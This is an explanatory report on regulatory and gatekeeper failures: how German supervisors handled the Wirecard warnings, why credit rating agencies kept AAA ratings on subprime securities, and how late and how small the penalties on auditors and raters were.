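In April 2015 the *Financial Times* (FT) began a series of blog posts called "House of Wirecard". Among other things, the FT asked about the subsidiaries that relied on partners. Across the group, the money owed to Wirecard from card payments roughly matched what Wirecard owed in turn, but at these subsidiaries the matching debts seemed to be missing. In November the FT asked why Wirecard was paying about €340 million for Indian payment businesses whose key assets had been worth €46 million on paper a year earlier.

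In February 2016 Zatarra, a research firm that had never published anything, accused Wirecard of fraud and money laundering. BaFin responded by investigating investors who might have used the report to manipulate the market through short selling, a bet that a share price will fall. It also asked FREP to treat Wirecard as a risk when choosing companies to examine, and in May it sent FREP an article from *Der Spiegel* about the allegations.

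FREP was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, which it had picked by rotation. On September 29, 2016, a whistleblower emailed FREP about the missing debts and included links to the FT posts. FREP closed the examination on December 1 without finding an error.

The German business magazine *Manager Magazin* raised much the same doubts in February 2017, and BaFin asked FREP whether it had dealt with them. FREP asked Wirecard for information and received a press release, two short analyst studies and a breakdown of the disputed balances. Within five days it decided there were no concrete signs of false accounting, although its internal report noted that a €250 million item in the article remained unexplained. BaFin agreed, reasoning in a memo that even if the accounts did not "communicate the business of Wirecard in an intelligible manner", that broke no accounting rule.

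FREP did not select Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination. The examination of the 2014 accounts could not properly cover the Indian purchase, which first appeared in the 2015 accounts. The purchase price equaled about 11 percent of Wirecard's total assets.

FREP's selection method helps to explain the gap. After FREP had examined a large company, rotation would not normally bring it up again for four or five years, though FREP could still choose it because of risk. Concrete evidence of an error led to an examination automatically, while vaguer warning signs put a company in a pool from which FREP drew 40 percent at random. FREP says that when it chose companies for 2015, its open examination of 2014 already covered the allegations, and that it knew of no new ones for the next two years. If it had put Wirecard in the pool in both of those later years, and the draws were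 independent, the chance of at least one examination would have been 64 percent.

Both authorities also paid little attention to the foreign press. FREP's media committee read German publications, and BaFin's daily press summary included foreign ones only in exceptional cases. BaFin relied on FREP to analyze the coverage. FREP told ESMA that it had learned of the FT posts only in February 2017, but ESMA noted that the whistleblower's email and the *Spiegel* article had both mentioned them in 2016.

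### BaFin's action against short sellers and journalists

On January 28, 2019, an anonymous whistleblower sent BaFin a preliminary report by Rajah & Tann, a law firm that had looked into Wirecard's business in Singapore. BaFin did not give the report to FREP, because confidentiality rules required the whistleblower's consent. On January 30, the FT began publishing articles about forged and backdated contracts in Singapore, and reported that the law firm had found evidence of serious offenses.

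BaFin opened an investigation into market manipulation on February 1. On February 15 it asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018, and on February 18 it banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard shares for two months. On April 10 it filed a criminal complaint against market participants and two journalists.

The ban lent credence to Wirecard's claim that its critics were manipulating its shares, according to MBT Magazine's *Lawmakers Fault Minister, Auditor in Financial Tech Collapse*. BaFin had some grounds to suspect the critics. After an earlier dispute over Wirecard's 2007 accounts, courts had convicted some market participants of insider trading or market abuse. ESMA, which later criticized BaFin's handling of the accounts, had given the ban a favorable opinion. But people who bet against a company may be trying to profit from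 accurate information, and BaFin could have pursued them while scrutinizing the accounts much more closely.

By then the FT had moved on to the third-party business. On March 29, 2019, it questioned whether the partners' revenues and customers existed. Reporters had looked for partners' offices in Dubai and the Philippines and found them tiny or nonexistent. On April 24 the paper reported that three partners had supplied about 95 percent of Wirecard's 2016 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Wirecard published its 2018 accounts the next day, with an unqualified opinion from EY.

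FREP's examination stayed focused on Singapore, even though FREP did not consider the sums there material to the group. It added the third-party business only on October 30, after the FT had published internal documents listing 34 clients of the Dubai partner. Eight of these clients had stopped trading by the time the documents recorded business from them, and 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were labels for groups of customers. KPMG could not test this explanation because Wirecard did not give it the real names.

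Wirecard had hired KPMG on October 21, and FREP decided within days to wait for the results. The official examination now depended on an investigation that Wirecard itself had commissioned. FREP did not ask for KPMG's terms of engagement until December 17 and received them only on January 21, 2020.

KPMG's report came out on April 28. BaFin began investigating Wirecard's statements about the report the next day, and on June 2 it filed a criminal complaint against the company for misleading investors. But on May 14 BaFin still saw no substantial doubts about FREP's examination of the accounts. It told ESMA that KPMG's report "contained red flags" but could also have pointed to bad bookkeeping. BaFin reported suspected accounting fraud to prosecutors on June 18, after EY had told it about the forged confirmations. On June 22 Wirecard admitted that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist.

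### ESMA's findings

ESMA's review, published on November 3, 2020, gave both FREP and BaFin its highest rating for staffing and skill. The team that examined the 2014 accounts averaged more than 26 years of experience. But ESMA disagreed with their judgments. It thought FREP should have looked more closely at the parts of the accounts that mattered most to Wirecard's business, been more skeptical of the company's answers, and treated the press reports as a reason to examine the later accounts. It rated FREP's selection and examination work from 2015 to 2018 as only "partially" meeting expectations, a grade it reserves for severe deficiencies.

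A lack of resources therefore does not explain why FREP did not select the 2015 to 2017 accounts. FREP had never fully spent the part of its budget meant for special examinations, and asking harder questions in 2017 would not have required a large team. Resources might have mattered later. KPMG's investigation reportedly cost around €10 million and occupied up to 40 people, while FREP's entire yearly budget was about €6.2 million.

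Secrecy did more damage. BaFin's market abuse and accounting staff did not discuss important press articles with each other, and at least one complaint that should have raised concern never reached the accounting staff. BaFin and FREP could not freely exchange information either.

ESMA had already reported this last problem in 2017, when it reviewed the German authorities against some of the same guidelines. It recommended that they keep in closer contact when choosing and examining companies. It did not publish its detailed report on Germany until July 15, 2020, about three weeks after Wirecard's insolvency. This additional layer of oversight had found a real weakness, but the weakness was still there when Wirecard collapsed.

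ESMA tended to believe that additional steps in the examination of the 2018 accounts might have revealed the fraud earlier. But it accepted that broader powers might not have produced enough evidence for a report to prosecutors before June 2020. Its reviewers also acknowledged that they could not entirely rule out the influence of hindsight.

### Conflicts of interest

BaFin told ESMA that a very small proportion of its market abuse staff with access to inside information had traded Wirecard shares or derivatives between 2018 and mid-2020. BaFin argued that this was not insider trading, because a superior reviewed every trade. No one on its accounting team had traded, but BaFin could not say whether any of them owned Wirecard shares, because it did not track its staff's holdings. FREP, by contrast, required everyone involved in its Wirecard examinations to declare that they neither owned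 nor traded the shares.

BaFin allowed some of its own investigators to trade in Wirecard while it was investigating other people's trades in the company. ESMA was concerned that such conflicts of interest could compromise the market information on which the accounting team relied. The trades do not show that anyone at BaFin protected Wirecard for personal gain.

Ralf Bose, the head of APAS, also bought and sold Wirecard shares in spring 2020. He admitted this to the Bundestag inquiry that December and lost his post over it. While he held the shares, he was in charge of overseeing EY and had a financial interest in one of its most controversial clients.

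There was also a risk that the finance ministry would influence BaFin. BaFin sent the ministry at least 17 reports on Wirecard between 2016 and 2020, some of them before taking the action they described. ESMA found no evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin, but it did not have a full record of phone calls between the two. The Bundestag inquiry later criticized the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, who denied that he was responsible, DW reported. Chancellor Angela Merkel, who had lobbied for Wirecard on a trip to China in 2019, told the inquiry that the company had received no special treatment.

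### The replies from FREP and BaFin

Both authorities disputed ESMA's findings in statements attached to its review. FREP wrote that European rules required it to look for errors, and that its powers and resources were not suited to uncovering sophisticated fraud by a company's managers. Because the law required it to rely on cooperation, it had assumed that Wirecard's documents were genuine. It added that most of the press had admired Wirecard at the time.

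FREP's best argument is that even a much better examination of Wirecard's 2014 accounts might have found nothing, because, according to prosecutors citing a key witness, managers decided to carry out the fraud only in late 2015. But by the same account, the fraud was under way during the next three years, which makes the failure to examine those years' accounts harder to defend.

BaFin replied that it had no authority to supervise FREP and that repeating FREP's work would have been wasteful. It had passed the *Manager Magazin* article on to FREP, which assured BaFin in writing that it had considered the allegations. BaFin argued that without specific evidence of an error, it could not lawfully have demanded another examination in 2017, and that doing so would have been disproportionate. It also denied that a lack of powers had delayed its report to prosecutors, and said that it had not had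 enough facts.

BaFin could reasonably rely on a specialist panel in routine cases, but FREP's assurance rested largely on information from Wirecard, and BaFin had no access to the underlying file. When BaFin accepted FREP's answer, it therefore added a second approval but no independent check. BaFin had also told ESMA that it could not obtain account information from banks, the evidence that would have settled the matter.

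## How did risky mortgage securities keep top credit ratings until 2007?

The credit rating agencies misjudged a whole market, whereas Andersen and EY each approved the false accounts of a single company. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest agencies, gave AAA ratings to thousands of securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 93 percent of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2006 and 91 percent of those issued in 2007 had fallen to junk (below BBB-) by February 2010. The report drew on hundreds of thousands of documents from the two agencies.

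### How a pool of risky loans produces AAA securities

To sell mortgages to investors, a bank gathers thousands of them into a pool and issues residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), which pay investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments. The bank divides the investors' claims into layers, called tranches. Investors in the top tranche are paid first, and those in the bottom tranche take the first losses.

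Suppose a $100 million pool has a top tranche of $80 million, a middle one of $15 million and a bottom one of $5 million. If defaults cost the pool $4 million, the bottom tranche absorbs the whole loss. The top tranche loses nothing until losses pass $20 million. An agency can therefore reasonably rate the top tranche AAA even if it expects many of the borrowers to default.

The agency's model estimates the pool's losses and how large the cushion under the top tranche must be. The bank wants a small cushion because it can then sell more AAA securities and make more profit on the deal.

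Banks then repeated the process. They might put BBB securities from 100 mortgage pools into a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) and divide the combined payments into new tranches. The top tranches could again receive AAA ratings.

### What happens when defaults move together

The size of the cushion depends on how likely borrowers are to default at the same time. In a hypothetical pool of 100 equal loans, each loan has a 10 percent chance of default and pays nothing if it defaults. The top tranche loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If the defaults are independent, about 10 loans will default, and the chance of more than 20 is about 0.08 percent, or 1 in 1,200.

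Now suppose that defaults depend on house prices. There is a 10 percent chance of a slump, in which each loan has a 46 percent chance of default. Without a slump, that chance is 6 percent. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 10 percent. But in a slump about 46 loans default, and the top tranche is almost certain to lose money. Its overall chance of a loss is now about 10 percent, more than 100 times what it was before.

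Mixing loans from different cities protects investors against local trouble, such as a factory closing, but not against a nationwide fall in house prices. CDOs had the same weakness. For example, a security might pay unless two BBB securities both fail, each of which has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the two are independent, the new security fails 1 percent of the time. This rises to 4 percent if the second fails in 40 percent of the cases in which the first does, and to 8.5 percent if it fails in 85 percent of them.

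These numbers resemble S&P's own. Richard Gugliada, who had run its CDO group, told the Senate subcommittee that S&P set the probability of correlated defaults among RMBS at 40 out of 100. The crisis showed, he said, that it should have been 80 or 90. (S&P's model ran 100,000 simulations of a whole pool, so the actual effect on its ratings would differ from the two-security example.)

### Who could have stopped a bad rating

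At a rating agency, an analyst ran the bank's loan data through the model, discussed the structure with the bank, and took a recommendation to a committee of analysts and managers, who voted on it. The process took two to six weeks, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing memo *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010).

The committees could fail under pressure. In 2005 an S&P analyst complained that three colleagues had voted no in writing, and that four "mystery voters" were then said to have voted yes. At Moody's, a senior analyst thought a committee's request about a UBS deal was reasonable but proposed giving in to the bank, partly because the closing date was near.

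Another agency could check a rating by giving a lower grade. Moody's, S&P and the smaller Fitch issued about 98 percent of all ratings, so in practice this check depended on three firms that competed for the same customers.

Investors could investigate the loans themselves, but few had much reason to. According to a 1997 handbook for federal bank examiners, investors generally accepted the major agencies' ratings instead. Many rules also relied on ratings. Some pension funds and insurers could hold only limited amounts of junk-rated investments, and banks had to set aside more capital for riskier assets. AAA subprime securities satisfied these rules and paid more than other AAA investments. Investors who wanted to look further had trouble. In January 2007 the asset manager BlackRock asked S&P and other agencies how to open the "black box" that determined the size of the cushions.

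Since 1975, the SEC had recognized certain agencies whose ratings counted under federal rules, but no statute defined what that status meant until 2006. In his statement to the Senate, Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, listed the SEC's lack of oversight first among the causes of the failure (Raiter, 2010, *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*).

### The warning from Enron and the 2006 law

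The agencies had missed a large collapse a few years earlier. All three kept Enron's debt at investment grade (BBB- or better) until November 28, 2001, four days before Enron filed for bankruptcy. Enron had hidden much of its debt, so the agencies could say it had deceived them, but the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs criticized them for a lack of diligence.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ordered the SEC to study the credit rating agencies. In January 2003 the SEC reported that the agencies' potential conflicts of interest had increased in recent years. It also relayed a concern that an agency might be tempted to rate a large issue too favorably because of the fee and the prospect of more business. Congress held hearings on the agencies in 2005.

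The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of September 2006 set out how agencies could gain official recognition and strengthened the SEC's oversight of them, but it prohibited the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. One reasonable argument for this ban is that a government that can tell agencies how to grade debt might be tempted to influence the grades. The ban also left the SEC in much the same position as Deloitte when it reviewed Andersen. The SEC could check whether an agency followed its procedures, but it could not make the agency replace a bad model.

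The law took effect in June 2007, a few weeks before the mass downgrades began, so its ban cannot explain the ratings of 2004 to 2006. It does show how little Congress had asked of the SEC after five years of warnings.

### Competition for deals

Until the 1929 crash, the agencies earned their money from investors. In 1970 they began charging the sellers of the securities they rated, which is called the issuer-pays model. At the height of the mortgage boom, the agencies charged from $50,000 to more than $1 million to rate an RMBS or a CDO. Moody's revenue from these ratings rose from $61 million in 2002 to $208 million in 2006. S&P's revenue from all ratings rose from $517 million in 2002 to $1.16 billion in 2007, and the share from structured finance, which includes mortgage securities, grew from 36 to 48 percent.

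Under the issuer-pays model, a bank can take its business to whichever agency offers the highest grade, a practice known as rating shopping. In 2004 S&P lost a large deal for the Japanese bank Mizuho because it required a cushion against losses at least 10 percent bigger than Moody's did. An S&P employee wrote that the agency needed to "address this now in preparation for the future deals." In 2006 a UBS banker heard that S&P was making its mortgage model stricter and warned that UBS might have to use only Moody's and Fitch for its CDOs. Moody's faced the same pressure in February 2007, when a Chase banker complained that another agency would grade a deal three notches higher. A Moody's manager replied that a colleague was looking into adjustments to the methodology that should help.

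Some employees objected. One wrote in 2005 that "screwing with criteria to 'get the deal'" put S&P's whole franchise at risk. In October 2007, Moody's chief credit officer told its chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers wanted high ratings and investors did not want downgrades. McDaniel later agreed at the Senate hearing that rating shopping existed then and still did.

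Banks also tried to choose their analysts. Richard Michalek, a Moody's analyst with a reputation for making too many comments on deal documents, testified that his managers told him he was "not welcome" on some banks' deals. His superior at the time corroborated this. Another Moody's manager, Yuri Yoshizawa, said she had taken analysts off deals to protect them from abusive bankers, but she could not recall banning a banker instead. Whatever the motive, clients who disliked a strict reviewer got a new one, much as Enron did when Andersen removed Carl Bass from its account.

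Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 shows how a deal could get investment-grade ratings despite analysts' doubts. In the spring of 2007 S&P's analysts complained that a UBS banker would not model the payments according to S&P's criteria. A senior director saw no reason to put up with this and added, "Deals likely not to perform." The analysts kept working on the deal. One tranche narrowly failed the test for its BBB grade until an analyst found what she called a mistake that had made the model too strict. On April 10 S&P gave investment grades to all but one of the nine tranches, including three AAAs. Moody's issued similar ratings, then cut all but one of the securities to junk that October, and the CDO went into liquidation in 2008. The correction may have been right under S&P's rules, but analysts were looking for a way to pass a deal that a senior colleague expected to fail.

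In *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010), the subcommittee's chairman recounted that when an analyst questioned the terms of a deal, a banker said "IBG-YBG", short for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone."

Messages like these call for some caution, because investigators picked them from an enormous number. Levin had to correct one of them. The subcommittee had published an email in which Merrill Lynch agreed to pay Moody's a higher fee on the understanding that they would look for "some middle ground" on the ratings. A longer version turned up the day before the hearing, and it included Moody's reply that its analysis should be independent of any discussion of fees. The emails show that bankers applied pressure and that analysts sometimes gave in, but not how many ratings would have been different without that pressure.

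### Old models and overworked analysts

The agencies had little data on the loans they were now rating. Subprime loans had become common only during a long rise in house prices, so their record gave almost no evidence of how borrowers would behave when prices fell. A former Moody's manager compared using this data to forecasting the weather in Hawaii from a century of records in Antarctica.

Buying more loan data did not necessarily improve S&P's model. In 2002 S&P bought records on about 640,000 loans, and an equation based on them predicted fewer defaults on adjustable-rate loans than on fixed-rate ones. S&P found this implausible and left the equation out of its model. It bought data on another 2.9 million loans in 2005. Raiter testified that his analysts had by then developed better ways to predict defaults, but that managers would not pay to implement them. He thought the managers saw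 no point because S&P already rated at least 92 percent of the market and a better model would not bring in more revenue.

Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model from 2002 to 2006. Until December 2006, it did not use that model for subprime pools. Instead, it compared each new pool with subprime pools it had already rated, so any mistake in the old ratings could carry over into the new ones.

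Both agencies did eventually make their models stricter. S&P had a new CDO model nearly ready in the summer of 2005 but took more than a year to put it into use, largely because it could not decide what to do about the CDOs it had already rated. In March 2005 an S&P director wrote that a new mortgage model could have come out months earlier if S&P had not needed to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers" to protect its market share. (Alt-A loans required little or no proof of income.)

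In July 2006 S&P began to require 40 percent more protection against losses for new subprime securities, and Moody's raised its requirement by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006. Neither agency retested its existing subprime ratings with its new model. They told the Senate subcommittee that borrowers' actual payments were a better guide than a model. That is a fair point for old loans, but many of these loans were less than a year old, and their borrowers had not yet faced higher interest rates or falling house prices. Several S&P managers and analysts told the investigators that the real reasons were a lack of staff and fear of disrupting the market.

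The staff shortage was severe. In 1999 the CDO group at Moody's had seven lawyers for 40 to 60 deals a year, or fewer than 9 deals per lawyer. In 2006 it had about twelve lawyers for more than 600 deals, or about 50 per lawyer. In 2007 about 26 people at Moody's monitored more than 13,000 CDO securities. McDaniel testified that Moody's had open positions but could not fill them as quickly as the market grew. Still, the agencies had money to spend, as their operating margins averaged 53 percent from 2000 to 2007.

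Ernestine Warner, who led the monitoring of existing mortgage ratings at S&P, spent two years asking for more staff. In February 2007 a colleague told her the ratings would not last the year. "We do not have the resources to support what we are doing now," she wrote. Yet almost half of her staff had been helping to rate new deals, which brought in more revenue. Her superior, Peter D'Erchia, said he had pressed in late 2006 for many more subprime downgrades. He then received a disappointing evaluation, which he blamed on the disagreement over downgrades, and in 2008 he lost his position.

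Other employees were cynical about the business. One S&P analyst joked in April 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." Another hoped to be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters."

### The downgrades and the SEC's examination

House prices peaked in 2006, and by January 2007 nearly 10 percent of subprime loans were behind on payments. But the agencies kept issuing AAA ratings. S&P issued more than 1,500 new mortgage ratings in the first week of July 2007, almost as many as in an average month that spring.

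On July 10, 2007, Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities. S&P put 612 on watch the same day and downgraded 498 of them two days later. On January 30, 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 8,200 mortgage securities and CDOs. Some investors had to sell whatever fell below investment grade, other buyers disappeared, and the market for these securities collapsed. Neither agency could give the subcommittee any meaningful records of how it had decided on the July downgrades.

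Three days after S&P's first announcement, the head of its European structured finance ratings warned colleagues that "an Arthur Andersen event" was possible. He thought arrogance would be the cause if it happened, because greed played so little part in the company's motives.

The SEC examined Moody's, S&P and Fitch only after the downgrades had started. Its staff reported in July 2008 that the agencies had not hired enough people to keep up with the growth in deals, seemed to have little understanding of some complex deals, and were not properly monitoring old ratings. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies*, the report also raised significant questions about conflicts of interest at all three agencies. The banks that arranged the deals influenced which agency got the work, and a few banks arranged most of the deals, so an agency that lost one bank's business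 could lose many deals.

The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said it would take more evidence to connect any single internal message to a specific problem, according to CFO. The SEC announced that all three rating agencies had agreed to broad reforms. The SEC's examination found much of what the Senate later found, which suggests that an earlier examination could have found at least the staff shortage and the backlog of old ratings.

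### Why the ratings were wrong

The agencies' main defense is that almost nobody foresaw how far house prices would fall. The record of safer mortgages gives this some support. The subcommittee's 2011 report includes the share of AAA securities that had fallen to junk by February 2010:

| Year issued | Backed by prime fixed-rate loans | Backed by subprime loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3% | 11% |
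| 2005 | 39% | 53% |
| 2006 | 81% | 93% |
| 2007 | 92% | 91% |

Prime loans go to borrowers with good credit. If the agencies had merely been too generous to subprime deals, the securities backed by prime loans should have held up far better. Instead, both kinds failed in large numbers, and the year of issue mattered more than the type of borrower. That pattern fits a mistake about house prices that ran through all the ratings. (A fall to junk is not itself a default, so the table overstates how much money investors lost.)

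Some regulators made the same mistake. In 2004 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, thought a nationwide plunge in house prices unlikely. But it also warned that losses on subprime and other high-risk loans might rise if prices fell. The agencies had published warnings of their own. Moody's had been doing so since July 2003, and in September 2005 S&P released a report on the housing market called *Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?*

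Even a small chance of a slump can also rule out an AAA rating, because AAA investments had historically had an expected loss below 0.05 percent. If an agency thought there was a 5 percent chance of a slump, and that a slump would cost the top tranche a tenth of its value, the expected loss would be 0.5 percent, ten times too high for an AAA. The agencies could have seen that an AAA was too high without predicting the collapse, but they did not take its possibility seriously in their assumptions about correlation.

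Both agencies partly blamed false information about borrowers, but this is a weaker excuse, because neither had checked whether anyone had verified the loan data it received. Raiter testified that S&P discouraged its analysts from even using the term "due diligence" for fear that it would make the company liable. When Fitch finally looked at 45 loan files in 2007, it found signs of fraud or misrepresentation in almost every one. Fitch had deliberately chosen risky loans, many with early missed payments, so the share in the whole market was surely lower. But any of the agencies could have made this simple check years before.

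By 2006 both agencies had better models and had concluded that new subprime deals needed much more protection, but they left the ratings on old deals unchanged. The conflict of interest explains this better than honest error does. Downgrades would have angered the banks that paid for the ratings, and monitoring old deals earned less than rating new ones. The subcommittee concluded that accurate ratings were not in either company's short-term financial interest.

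The issuer-pays model was more than thirty years old when the ratings went wrong, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Several former Moody's analysts said the company's culture changed around 2000, when managers began to put more weight on market share. By then a few banks were bringing in a lot of business, and each could credibly threaten to take it to another agency. This rating shopping made an old conflict of interest much more dangerous. It also made competition a weaker check, because the strictest agency was the most likely to lose the deal.

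Rules that relied on ratings added to the demand for high ratings. Because of them, banks needed high grades and many investors asked few questions, but the rules did not specify how large a cushion against losses the agencies should require. An agency could have required a larger cushion and still issued AAA ratings, though the AAA tranches would have been smaller.

The most likely account combines these causes. The agencies first underestimated the risk of a nationwide slump, and many of their employees probably did so sincerely. Gary Witt, a former manager at Moody's who had tried to improve its CDO model in 2005, said he had not thought the ratings were wrong, only that the company was spending far too little to get them right. The pressure to win deals then made correcting the error slower and more expensive. If investors had paid for the ratings, the agencies would have had less reason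 to please the banks, but they would have had the same poor data, and investors who already owned the securities did not want downgrades either.

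## Why did the threat of penalties not prevent these failures?

Andersen, EY, S&P and Moody's all received penalties, ranging from €500,000 to $1.375 billion, but most came years after the work being punished.

| Penalty | Delay after the misconduct | Who paid | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen, 2001: $7 million for its Waste Management audits | 4 to 9 years | The firm; three partners paid another $120,000 | About seven weeks of Enron's fees in 2000 |
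| Andersen, 2002: $500,000 for destroying Enron documents | 1 year | The firm, until the Supreme Court reversed the conviction | 1 percent of Enron's fees in 2000 |
| EY Germany, 2023: €500,000 and a partial two-year ban | 4 to 6 years | The firm; five auditors faced separate penalties | Less than 0.03 percent of a year's revenue |
| S&P, 2015: $1.375 billion | 7 to 11 years | The parent company, and so its shareholders | 1.2 times its revenue from all ratings in 2007 |
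| Moody's, 2017: $864 million | 9 to 13 years | The company, and so its shareholders | 4 times its revenue from mortgage securities ratings in 2006 |

### Andersen's penalties

In June 2001, less than six months before Enron went bankrupt, the SEC penalized Andersen for its audits of Waste Management, a trash-hauling company. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) recounts that the SEC found Andersen had knowingly or recklessly issued false audit reports from 1992 to 1997. Waste Management had to correct its earnings by $1.43 billion, then a record. Andersen paid $7 million without admitting or denying wrongdoing, and a court order barred it from violating the securities laws again. It had recently paid $110 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders of Sunbeam, another client.

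By that June, Andersen had already signed its opinions on all four years of accounts that Enron later restated. The penalty came too late to influence those opinions, although Andersen's leaders must have known for some time that the SEC was investigating.

The penalty also did little for discipline inside the firm. The SEC suspended one partner, Robert Kutsenda, for improper professional conduct. By the time the SEC announced the suspension, Andersen had promoted him to managing partner of global risk management, where part of his job was to limit the firm's exposure to lawsuits. According to Brickey, he also devised the policy on keeping and destroying client records that became central to the Enron case.

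The court order made a second offense much more dangerous for Andersen, and Brickey argues that it gave the firm a strong reason to avoid prosecution by any means. On October 19, 2001, Enron told Andersen's audit team that the SEC had opened an inquiry. Four days later the team began destroying Enron documents on a large scale. It stopped on November 9, the day after Andersen received a subpoena. The earlier penalty may therefore have made matters worse, because an overseer that fears a heavy punishment has more to gain from hiding evidence.

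A grand jury indicted Andersen for obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it that June. The judge fined the firm $500,000 and imposed five years' probation. The SEC had sought $500 million in failed settlement talks before the indictment. But the fine hardly mattered by then, because SEC rules barred a firm with a felony conviction from auditing public companies without a waiver. Andersen closed its public audit practice at the end of August, and its US workforce soon fell from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000.

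In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The law made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade others to destroy documents, and the trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The Court held that the law required some awareness of wrongdoing. Prosecutors decided not to try the firm again, although the ruling did not establish that it was innocent.

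David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audits, pleaded guilty to obstruction in April 2002 and testified against Andersen. After the Supreme Court's ruling, a judge let him withdraw his plea, and prosecutors dropped the charge. In 2008 he settled a civil case with the SEC, which barred him from practicing before it as an accountant. No one from Andersen went to prison over Enron, whereas Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, agreed to a ten-year sentence in his plea deal.

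The criminal case against Andersen was about destroying documents, and no court convicted the firm or any of its partners over the audits. Enron's investors did sue over the audits, but nearly all of the roughly $7.2 billion they recovered came from banks that had done business with Enron. Andersen's American firm paid $72.5 million, years after it had stopped auditing.

### EY's fine and the lawsuits over Wirecard

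APAS, the German audit watchdog, announced in April 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in the Wirecard audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of "public interest" companies, a category that includes listed companies and banks. The ban did not cover renewals, so EY could keep its existing audit clients. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reports that APAS also sanctioned five auditors but could not punish seven others because they had returned their licenses.

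The €500,000 fine was tiny for EY, which takes in roughly €2 billion a year in Germany. Prosecutors put the banks' losses from Wirecard at €3.1 billion, about 6,200 times the fine, according to The Independent's *EY fined over audits of failed German payments firm Wirecard* (2023). Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits* reports that individual auditors faced penalties of €23,000 to €300,000. The larger penalties probably hurt those auditors much more than the €500,000 fine hurt EY.

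EY's British firm was fined far more for a less notorious failure. Britain's Financial Reporting Council announced a fine of £4.875 million for the 2017 and 2018 audits of the travel company Thomas Cook in *Sanctions against Ernst & Young LLP and Richard Wilson* (2025). The regulator did not allege that any figure in the accounts was wrong or that the auditors had acted deliberately. It based the fine partly on the firm's revenue and ordered EY to review some other audits for similar faults. This penalty still took more than six years to impose.

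Whether EY acted intentionally matters a great deal for the lawsuits. In 2020, APAS told prosecutors that it saw signs of possible crimes by EY's auditors. Its final decision described the audits as negligent, in some cases grossly negligent, but did not establish criminal intent, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). People familiar with the firm said that EY was relieved, and that this was a key reason it dropped its appeal. The prosecutors' investigation of EY partners was still open in April 2024.

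The law that applied to these audits capped a merely negligent auditor's liability at €4 million per audit of a listed company, according to a 2020 paper by the Bundestag's research service. The investors' claims concern five years of accounts, so the most such an auditor would owe is €20 million. About 50,000 shareholders have registered claims of €8.5 billion in Wirecard's insolvency, more than 400 times that amount.

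Those shareholders are unlikely to recover their money from Wirecard. Fiedler's *BGH* (2025) reports that the insolvent company has about €650 million in assets and that the Federal Court of Justice ruled in November 2025 that shareholders do not rank as ordinary creditors. Bloomberg Law's *Wirecard Investors Drop Fraud Case as Recovery Money Fizzles Out* (2025) reports that American investors dropped their proposed class action that month, including their claims against an EY affiliate, after telling the court that there was no money to recover.

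EY is solvent, so it is the main target of investors' lawsuits in Germany. Many investors had joined a model proceeding, in which one court decides questions common to many suits. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that claims against EY did not belong in that proceeding (case III ZB 7/25). *Wirecard-Skandal* (Knauth, 2026) explains that this kind of proceeding covers false information given to the capital market, and that Wirecard's managers, not EY, published the accounts along with EY's opinions. Investors can still sue EY separately for breaching its duties as an auditor.

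The investors' lawyers welcomed the ruling because they can now resume suits that had been on hold, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). The ruling came more than six years after Wirecard's collapse. The company's insolvency administrator is also suing EY. heise online's *Wirecard scandal* reports that the Federal Court of Justice has largely upheld his demand for information and access to EY's Wirecard files. This could make it easier to establish what EY knew.

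The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other managers began in December 2022. A verdict is due on January 14, 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). Braun denies the charges. EY is not on trial there, but the presiding judge has said in court that EY could have acted differently and that the fraud would then have come out more than a year earlier.

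Investors have had no success in claims against BaFin. German law treats the regulator as acting only in the public interest, so individual investors generally cannot claim damages from it. In 2024 the Federal Court of Justice let the rejection of one such claim stand, on the ground that BaFin's handling of Wirecard had at least been defensible. A submission to parliament from the Universität zu Köln (2021) argued that lawmakers should consider making BaFin liable for gross breaches of duty, because the argument that liability encourages auditors to be careful also applies to regulators. Liability might make a regulator more careful, but it might also make it reluctant to act against a company that could turn out to be honest, and it would not have given BaFin the power to question banks.

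### The rating agencies' settlements

The rating agencies had good reason to expect no penalty at all. American courts often treated credit ratings as opinions on matters of public concern, which the First Amendment protects in much the same way as a newspaper's editorials. In 2005 the federal court that handled the Enron lawsuits dismissed claims against the agencies partly for this reason. An SEC rule from the early 1980s also spared officially recognized agencies a liability that auditors have, for false statements in the documents companies use to sell new securities. (Congress repealed this exemption in 2010.)

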